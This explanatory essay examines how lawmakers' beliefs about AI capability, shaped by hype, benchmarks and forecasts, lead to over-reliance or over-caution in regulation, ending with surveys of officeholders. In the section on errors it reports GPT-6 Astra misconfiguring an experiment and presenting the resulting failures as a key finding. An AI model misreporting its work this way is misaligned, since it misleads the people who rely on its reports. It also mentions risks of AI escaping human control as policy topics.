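# How beliefs about AI's abilities affect regulation: hype, over-reliance and over-caution among lawmakers

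## What is the dispute over AI hype, and why does it matter for regulation?

Governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while companies, researchers and critics disagree about how capable it is. Some tell lawmakers that AI will soon surpass people at almost everything, while others say it is oversold and makes too many mistakes to deserve much trust. The dispute over AI hype is about which account fits the evidence. It matters for regulation because what lawmakers believe AI can do influences the checks they write into law.

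Two legislators preparing to vote on the same bill about AI in public services in late November 2026 might have very different views of what AI can do. One has read *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The other has read *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the research group Epoch AI, in which Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The first legislator comes away thinking that AI may soon surpass people, and the second that it is unreliable software, even though the documents were published only a week apart and neither legislator was misled by a false claim.

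### The terms of the dispute

AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Both a sales pitch and a warning of imminent catastrophe can be hype. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, reports a score of 98% on a very hard mathematics test. It also claims that the model is the most intelligent and best aligned in the world ("aligned" means, roughly, that a system pursues what people intend it to pursue). The score is a measurement, but the claim about alignment goes well beyond anything a mathematics test could support, whether or not it is true.

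A bold prediction is not hype merely because it is bold. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recounts. (A prediction can of course come true and still have outrun the evidence when someone made it.)

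Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. No public model does this. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard with many competing definitions. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. People who hear "superintelligence" when someone says "AGI" often misunderstand the claim, and a lawmaker who makes this mistake may take a fairly modest forecast for an extreme one.

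In psychology, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than a person. The same person can show both. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app without looking at the road signs, then refuse to use it after one wrong turn.

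The last two terms concern politics. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and leaves out others. "Nearly superintelligent" and "error-prone" are both frames, and a speaker can build either one using only true statements. Over-caution is restricting or refusing AI where the benefit lost exceeds the harm prevented, so judging whether a strict rule is over-cautious requires comparing the two.

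### The official, the agency and the lawmaker

People who argue about trust in AI often don't distinguish between people in quite different positions. In an office that pays disability benefits, for example, a caseworker sees that a model recommends stopping a payment, and either follows the recommendation or reads the medical evidence. The agency's managers bought the system some months earlier, based on a vendor's demonstration and perhaps a trial. Before that, a legislature passed the statute that determines whether the caseworker has to read the evidence.

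Researchers established automation bias in people like the caseworker, who must make a decision with a system's output in front of them. They did not show that it affects agencies that buy systems or lawmakers who write rules, so applying the term to a legislature is an analogy.

The analogy may be fair, but the three cases differ in ways that affect the remedy. The caseworker has the file but stops reading it, a lapse of attention that a better screen design or a lighter caseload might help prevent. The manager has no individual file to read and needs a good test of the system before buying it, on cases like the ones the office handles. The legislator usually sees no outputs, only testimony, news reports and the occasional demonstration, so a legislator who trusts AI too much has formed a mistaken belief rather than skipped a check. A legislator who votes for a ban after reading about one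 spectacular blunder looks much like a person in an algorithm aversion experiment who drops a system after seeing it err. But the legislator also has to answer to voters, and may have sound reasons for wanting a human to carry the responsibility.

The three positions are connected, though. Many AI laws rely on human oversight, a requirement that a person be able to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. Lawmakers write the requirement, but the caseworker has to carry it out with whatever system the agency bought. A legislature can hold an accurate view of AI and still write a rule that fails because the caseworker approves everything the system produces.

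### Too few checks and too many

A legislature can err by requiring too little. Suppose a statute lets the benefits office stop payments based on a model's reading of scanned medical forms, with nobody looking at the forms. Current models make mistakes most often when reading images, at least on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected the wrong answers of 18 models to questions that most people can solve, and traced 73% of them to visual perception. Under such a statute, some claimants would lose their income because a model misread a chart or a ticked box, a mistake that a person reading the form could have caught in a minute.

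Now suppose the statute instead forbids the office to publish any chart that AI has drawn. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a basic chart-making task from an earlier round of Epoch's test because the model Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A ban would make staff spend time on every chart and prevent very few errors, since an employee can compare a finished chart with its data before publication. This is a small example of over-caution. In larger cases, people go without services they need.

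One statute can contain both mistakes. This is rather likely if the legislature thinks of AI as a single thing, good or bad, because it will set the same level of checking for scanned forms and charts. Over-reliance is also easier to notice than over-caution, because a claimant whose payment stops can complain to a newspaper or a court, while a person who would have gained from a forbidden service usually never learns of it.

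### Why the evidence does not settle it

Some people think AI is close to superintelligence, and others think it is a failure. The dispute continues because the evidence as of late 2026 supports parts of both views, sometimes for the same model.

The strongest evidence that AI is highly capable comes from mathematics. Epoch AI built a set of test problems called FrontierMath with professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, typically by doing a few weeks of research in their own field and turning the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology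 outlet, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that at least one model had solved each problem. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution resembled his own.

Over the same months, AI also began to answer questions that, unlike test problems, had no known answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI solved alone or with people, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is perhaps the most famous in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved it on 20 November 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more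 than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of that rank around 2054.

Lists of solved problems don't show how often AI fails at such problems, and that failure rate is what a lawmaker deciding on checks needs most. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, takes up the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not." They chose 68 open problems in advance, all from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

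The 3% is a useful corrective to the headlines, because the same model that had just completed Tier 4 failed at 66 of 68 open problems when somebody counted every attempt. But it would be a mistake to read the figure as a ceiling. Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, the budget was modest, and within weeks OpenAI had posted a large collection of results from a stronger, unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of that output, lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and neighbouring fields.

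#### Forecasts

Predictions have changed with the results. Lifland and colleagues define a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August 2026, even the member of the group who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks (superintelligence, as defined above) at 35% to 65% before 2028. They want the industry to pause or slow down.

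Most of that shift came from one source. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Progress may really have been faster than a careful model allowed, or METR's figures may be off, since the 80% is a guess and METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's various methods agree more on the direction than on the date, which ranges from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

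Past forecasts offer a partial check on whether such forecasts are hype. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in the answer because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but many of the misses are large and easy to verify. For example, he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

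The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the opposite direction. It described a very fast rise to superintelligence, but when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to about 75%. A lawmaker who had dismissed the scenario as science fiction would have been further from the truth than one who had believed it but expected some delay. This record is a reason to take the November forecast seriously without treating 2027 as a fixed date.

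#### Errors

As Todd and most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on output and employment. Epoch's test of models on its own work suggests one explanation. Hong and colleagues graded models on jobs such as planning research and designing graphics, using the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, and a person must find and fix every fault before the rest is usable.

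One fault was in a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A hurried reader would have seen a competent write-up with a striking result.

In the November round, Hong tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but neither reached Epoch's standard on any of the tasks. The test is limited as evidence for lawmakers because it covers the work of one research organisation with exacting standards, and output that falls short of them can still save an employee time. But it does show that a model can lead the general rankings and still need supervision at an ordinary office job.

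*Humanity's First Exam* measures a different weakness, inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Under a stricter score, a model passes a family only if sixteen answers, four per variant, are all correct. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

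Some of the drop is plain arithmetic. If a model is right with probability 0.978 on every try, and the tries are independent, it gets sixteen in a row with probability

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70.$$

GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try score, 97.8%, yet it passed 92.4% of the families rather than 70%, because its errors are not independent. It fails the same few questions nearly every time and gets the rest right nearly every time. Allowing it four tries at a question, and counting any success, raises its score only to 97.9%. A public office would benefit from this predictability, but running the model twice and comparing the answers would be a poor safeguard, because the second run would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. Other models are more erratic. Across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it failed only sometimes.

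These error rates do not apply to everyday use because the exam concentrates on models' weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the top models scored on a single try.

The more useful finding for designing human oversight is that people and models struggle with different tasks. The raters did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had the most trouble with tasks that people find very easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. A caseworker who checks only the cases that look difficult will therefore tend to miss the model's mistakes.

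#### Both at once

Two frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, led Epoch's general index of AI ability in November 2026, but which of them did better depended on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on *Humanity's First Exam* but trailed Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, by 17 points on Epoch's office work. Fable 5.2 came ninth on the exam, passing 73.7% of the families. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it is often as good as an expert but remains well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors. The exam suggests that he slightly overrates the model's ability with pictures, but the sources agree that its abilities are uneven.

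The same model can therefore be both "nearly superintelligent" and "error-prone", and a lawmaker does not have to choose between the two descriptions. Whether anything catches the model's errors depends on the use. Mathematicians can have a computer verify a proof line by line, and *OpenAI Math Collection* marks the results that have such a proof, alongside OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". The benefits office has no equivalent check for a medical form, so an error that the caseworker misses reaches the claimant.

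## Why can the same belief about AI lead to more checks or to fewer?

The same belief about AI can lead to different votes because each vote also depends on a further assumption, often about what other people will do. Even if the first of the two legislators is right that AI will soon surpass people at almost everything, that could be a reason to pause development or to build the technology before China does. The second legislator, who thinks of AI as unreliable software, could demand tests before any agency buys a system, or could decide that software this clumsy needs no special law.

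### The assumption that decides the policy

Many people who think AGI is within reach want governments to stop it. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable and proposes a way to prevent anyone from building it. Milder proposals would require developers to get a licence to train advanced models, or to be able to shut those models down. California's AI safety bill of 2024, which was vetoed, included the shutdown requirement. These measures depend on governments being able to make developers comply, and on developers elsewhere not carrying on.

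Without that assumption, the same belief favours speed. If superintelligence is coming whatever one country does, a pause at home seems to help a rival. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes the remark as an example of language that derails regulation.

The belief can also support handing decisions to AI. If a system really outperforms the best humans, a person who reviews its decisions may add more errors than they remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has a section on which problems people could leave to an aligned superintelligence and which will arrive too early for that. Even some of the people most worried about AI consider the idea. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*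 (2025), the *AI 2027* team opposes giving current AI control of critical systems, but adds in a footnote that handing over important decisions might make sense one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or under control.

The belief that AI is error-prone can also lead to more checks or to fewer. It supports testing, liability for damage and human review if agencies will use the systems for important decisions anyway, but it supports leaving the market alone if buyers will soon notice the errors and drop the product. It can also lead a lawmaker to reject rules for frontier models as science fiction. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. A lawmaker who accepts that superintelligence is a fairy tale but overlooks the title's warning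 about harm has a reason to do nothing.

| Belief | Further assumption | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI is close to superintelligence | Governments can make developers stop, at home and abroad | A pause, licences, a shutdown requirement |
| AI is close to superintelligence | Rivals will continue regardless | A race, with few rules at home |
| AI is close to superintelligence | The system reliably pursues what people intend | Fewer human checks |
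| AI is error-prone | Agencies and companies will rely on it anyway | Testing, liability, human review |
| AI is error-prone | Buyers will drop bad systems | No special rules |
| AI is error-prone | Systems this weak cannot become dangerous | Rejection of frontier rules |

E-International Relations' *The Dangers of AI Hype* sorts the hype into four moods, each with its own policy response. "Bloom" (AI will improve public services) leads to adoption, "Boom" (it will make countries rich) to investment, "Gloom" (it will wreck democracies) to an arms race, and "Doom" (it may kill everyone) to moratoriums and regulation. The scheme usefully shows that fear can speed up AI development as well as slow it down, but the match between mood and policy is loose. The article puts the European Union's ban on certain surveillance systems under "Doom", although people can support such a ban without fearing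 extinction, because it deals with what governments and companies can already do with AI.

### Does talk of superintelligence crowd out ordinary rules?

By 2023 the British prime minister and the American president had both spoken publicly about AI that might surpass human thinking. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) examined the harm such talk could do. His strongest argument is that a government could in theory deal with both superintelligence and the AI already on sale, but in practice officials have limited time and political capital.

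He gives two examples. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI developers, but these covered only models more powerful than any then available, not the products the companies were already bringing to market. In Congress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licences for future models, said they were not meant for current ones, and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. A company can gain a lot by supporting rules that apply only to products it hasn't built yet.

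This argument is a specific form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI already causes. O'Shaughnessy's examples fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that Congress would have passed privacy or copyright rules if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, since lawmakers fail to pass such rules for many other reasons.

He also warned that belief in imminent superintelligence could justify policies with serious drawbacks. Licences for training would burden small companies and open-source developers more than large ones, and fear of a Chinese superintelligence could lead governments to restrict chip exports more than the benefits justify. Once AI becomes a matter for the National Security Council or the G7, civil rights groups and poorer countries no longer take part in the discussions.

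The best reply to O'Shaughnessy is that some of his premises look weaker now. He doubted that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems, and he credited AI's scientific discoveries to the people who had recast the problems for it. AI has since solved open mathematical problems on its own. He also expected rules aimed only at superintelligence to bring "minimal benefits", but that is true only if the danger is remote, which the two sides dispute. His question about costs still applies, and people who expect superintelligence should ask it too.

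*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is much harsher. It begins with a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked experts for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this the wrong metric because it isn't based on data and draws attention away from people whom automated systems are already hurting.

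Their examples are wrongful arrests caused by poor facial recognition matches and police who skipped an obvious check, not by superintelligence. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters, after software matched his driving licence photo to a frame from a video of someone else committing a theft. The detectives did not admit the mistake until Williams held the printed frame beside his face. In February 2023 police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours over a car theft after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

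Bender and Hanna object to the word "AI" because it covers chatbots, photo software, face recognition and programs that allocate benefits. A lawmaker impressed by a fluent chatbot may therefore trust an unrelated program that decides who gets a disability payment. They suggest asking what a particular system automates instead of talking about AI in general. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Bender listed questions for anyone deciding whether to use a system. The first is whether the output could possibly follow from the input, as a transcript can from a recording but a judgment of criminality can't from a photograph of a face. The others are whether anyone evaluated the system under conditions like those in which it will work, and what recourse people have if it harms them. She said that if the answers are unavailable, that is a strong reason to refuse to use the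 system.

A manager buying software for a benefits office could use those questions right away. But AI's recent results in mathematics make it harder to argue that AI is a con. The forum's range of 0 to 90% shows only that experts disagree enormously, and a guess made without data can be too low as easily as too high. The people issuing warnings may profit from them, but that tells us little about whether the warnings are right. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that AI leaders may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. None of these replies weakens the case for checking a face match before arresting someone.

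### Rules for models or rules for their use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI is powerful but oppose many of the rules proposed for frontier models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come mostly when people put it to use, so governments should act at that stage. They give the example of email fraud. A request for a persuasive message can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so restricting the model either blocks honest users or fails to stop dishonest ones. An email filter, by contrast, works regardless of who wrote the message.

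Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that protection against one kind of AI risk can make another kind worse. Licences and bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is an ordinary technology, such rules leave a few companies in control of it, and a flaw in one company's model becomes a flaw in every service built on it. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread through Windows computers because so many people ran the same software. They call such restrictions nonproliferation and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. They admit that another of their proposals, encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence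 harder to control.

They also object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model of one, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They further argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They call the risk that an AI system pursues the wrong goals and causes a catastrophe "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this.

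The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that governments can set speculative risks aside. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports this objection. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative in exactly Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and astronomers could dismiss it only after further measurements. They were right to keep tracking the asteroid until then. If the measurements had taken twenty years, governments would have had to decide what to do before the results came in.

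The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its risks are abnormal. Replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers need not wait for companies to reorganise around AI. Slow adoption therefore offers no protection against criminal misuse, and their argument has to rest on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. They have some evidence for this from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws far faster than people. These tools came to be used mainly for defence, though the transition was rough and teenagers brought down major websites during it.

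The same essay gives the best practical argument against restricting models. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so a restriction gains a few months at most. But resilience depends on a government that can pass laws, fund defences for hospitals and schools, and make agencies cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government is bad at all of this. A legislator may be choosing between a flawed restriction that the president can impose next month and a better programme that Congress never funds.

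Their position has also moved since 2025. In the joint *Asterisk* essay, they agreed with the *AI 2027* authors that AI able to do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast proved wrong within about a year, at least in mathematics. In September 2026 Narayanan still saw no sign that superintelligence was close, but he argued that AI development without human involvement would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used. Such a rule would apply to how companies build models, whereas *AI as Normal Technology* had recommended that governments focus on how people use them.

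### Do governments believe too little?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think governments are making the opposite mistake from the one O'Shaughnessy feared. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they describe how a danger can go unaddressed even when many people in power have heard about it. Policymakers they meet in Washington often assume the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem, so each side has a reason to relax. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew.

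This argument is strong because it does not require anyone to be foolish or corrupt. It also explains how a politician can call for winning an AI race while taking no interest in whether anyone could control the resulting AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some politicians are thinking only of better chatbots. They quote an unnamed policy adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence.

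The evidence is thin, since it consists of private meetings and one adviser's impression. It is also partly out of date, because Trump has now talked about superintelligence, and about winning it, in a speech to world leaders. Taking the idea seriously was evidently not enough to make politicians want to stop.

Newport would reply that the machine Yudkowsky and Soares fear is many technical breakthroughs away, though he states this with more confidence than the evidence of late 2026 allows. Kapoor and Narayanan have a stronger objection, which holds even if the danger is real. They argue that the techniques are widely known, that there is no scarce material like enriched uranium to guard, and that a ban some countries ignored would delay the danger without preventing it. The strength of this objection depends on diplomacy. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest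 Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes major powers as beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, though it calls the evidence scattered. If those powers went on to enforce an agreement, a ban would look much less futile.

### When is a rule worth its cost?

These disagreements concern different quantities, and a short formula helps to keep them apart. Let $L$ be the loss that a rule is meant to prevent and $p$ the probability that the loss occurs without the rule. The rule costs $r$, which includes any benefits of AI that people give up because of it, and it averts a share $e$ of the expected loss. Without the rule, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, society pays $r$ and still expects to lose $(1-e)pL$. The rule is worth adopting if

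$$r + (1-e)pL < pL, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad e \times p \times L > r.$$

The lowest probability that justifies the rule is therefore

$$p^{*} = \frac{r}{eL}.$$

In an invented example, a licensing rule costs 2 units, the possible loss is 100 units, and the rule would avert 40% of the expected loss. A legislator should support the rule if they put the probability of the loss above $2/(0.4 \times 100)$, or 5%.

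Now suppose the legislator comes to believe that AI is far more capable. The possible loss rises to 200. A more capable technology is also more useful, so restricting it means giving up benefits of 8 instead of 2. Because there is more to gain, rivals keep pursuing it despite the rule, which then averts only 20% of the loss. The table shows these changes one at a time.

| Change in belief | $r$ | $L$ | $e$ | Threshold |
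|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI could do more damage | 2 | 200 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| Restricting it also gives up more benefit | 8 | 200 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Rivals also continue | 8 | 200 | 0.2 | 20% |

The threshold falls at first and then rises to four times its original level, so a legislator can become more afraid of AI and less willing to regulate it without being inconsistent. Suppose the legislator's estimate of $p$ also rises, from 4% to 10%. The expected loss grows fivefold, from 4 to 20. But the rule, which narrowly failed at the start with a benefit of 1.6 and a cost of 2, now fails by a wide margin, with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 8.

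The four sides disagree about different terms. Yudkowsky and Soares think $p$ is high and $L$ is everyone's life, so almost any rule with a real effect is worth adopting. O'Shaughnessy's argument is mainly about $r$, which includes shutting out small companies, tension with China, and time not spent on other AI problems. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate $p$ and that $e$ is low. For some restrictions they think $e$ is negative, because concentrating AI in a few companies would make a catastrophe more likely. No value of $p$ could justify a rule with a negative $e$. Bender and Hanna are concerned with a different loss, from harms such as false arrests, which already happen, so $p$ is close to 1. A rule with an $r$ of 2 that averts 40% of a certain loss is worth adopting once that loss exceeds 5, which is far less than the catastrophe in the example.

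The other arguments can be put in the same terms. Someone who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction sets $p$ at zero, so the size of the loss makes no difference. The "technopanic" argument is that other people's $p$ is too high because people habitually exaggerate the dangers of new technology. Talk of a race with China raises $r$ and lowers $e$. The argument for handing decisions to AI also raises $r$ and lowers $e$ for a rule requiring human review, since a reviewer who is worse than the system costs money and catches little.

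### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. That is reasonable when people can recover from the loss, but after extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake, while a legislature can repeal a rule that proves too strict. This is a reason to act at a lower probability than the formula gives. But restrictions can also be hard to remove. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency powers over AI would become permanent, though their own account of encryption's history is mildly reassuring. The US government restricted encryption software in the 1990s, and court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions.

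It also assumes that somebody knows the numbers. The experts at Schumer's forum gave answers from 0 to 90%, on both sides of 5% and of 20%, so they could have accepted every other figure in the example and still disagreed about the rule. Some rules are valuable mainly because they improve the estimates. A duty to report accidents may prevent little harm directly, but after a few years it would give lawmakers a better estimate of $p$.

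Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Police save time by relying on a face match, but the harm of a mistaken match falls on the person arrested, as it did on Robert Williams. A licensing scheme can ruin a small developer while protecting a large one from competition. The same problem arises between countries. Most of $r$ falls on the country that restricts its own AI companies, while the catastrophe it helps to prevent would harm the whole world. If each government counts only its own citizens' share of $L$, all of them may reject a rule that would be worth adopting for the world as a whole.

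## What do lawmakers believe about AI, and who shapes those beliefs?

Most officeholders who have answered surveys about AI want the government to regulate it, and many admit that they don't understand it well. Pollsters have seldom asked them how capable they expect AI to become. A legislator might support regulation out of worry about superintelligence or about hiring software that discriminates against women, and most polls would record the same answer either way.

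### Surveys of officeholders

The best samples come from local government in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

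These results are dated, and they don't show how many individuals changed their minds because each wave questioned different people. Hatz and colleagues also asked the officials what AI would do to the country by 2050. Large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%), while 62% expected faster innovation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of these questions but disagreed much more about policy. Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

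British MPs were about as unsure of themselves. YouGov questioned 108 of them in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The government at the time planned to leave AI to existing regulators, yet just 6% of MPs thought those regulators had the necessary skills, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The parties hardly differed, with 7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour MPs holding this view, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*. The 2024 election then replaced about half the House of Commons, so these figures are weak evidence about the present Parliament.

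More recent American polls are weaker evidence, and they mostly cover which level of government should write the rules. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 Ohio legislators answered in March 2026. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% state regulation. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% state regulation and 8% none. The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat's answer could change the party's figure by almost seven points. Most of the 40 used AI in their work, and only 3% thought people should avoid it.

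In Congress, 57% of aides favoured a mix of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), a summary that gives no sample size. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* adds that 37% wanted only federal rules, which is President Trump's position. However, only 11% of respondents to Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), thought this Congress was likely to pass a federal framework for AI (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans). The series polls senior aides such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass 2025*, 2025). All these polls came before the extinction warnings of September 2026, which may have changed some aides' views.

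#### How capable do they expect AI to become?

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American security practitioners, who answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including questions about AI's future abilities and the limits it should face. Most had worked in government, but only about a sixth of those had worked in or for Congress. 63% expected systems resembling AGI to arrive in 2032 or earlier, and they expected superintelligence about five years after that. 87% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years.

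The same respondents widely agreed that current models make too many mistakes to work without human supervision, while also believing that AI may soon surpass people. They also supported firm limits. For example, 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56% wanted to ban lethal autonomous systems that act without human authorisation.

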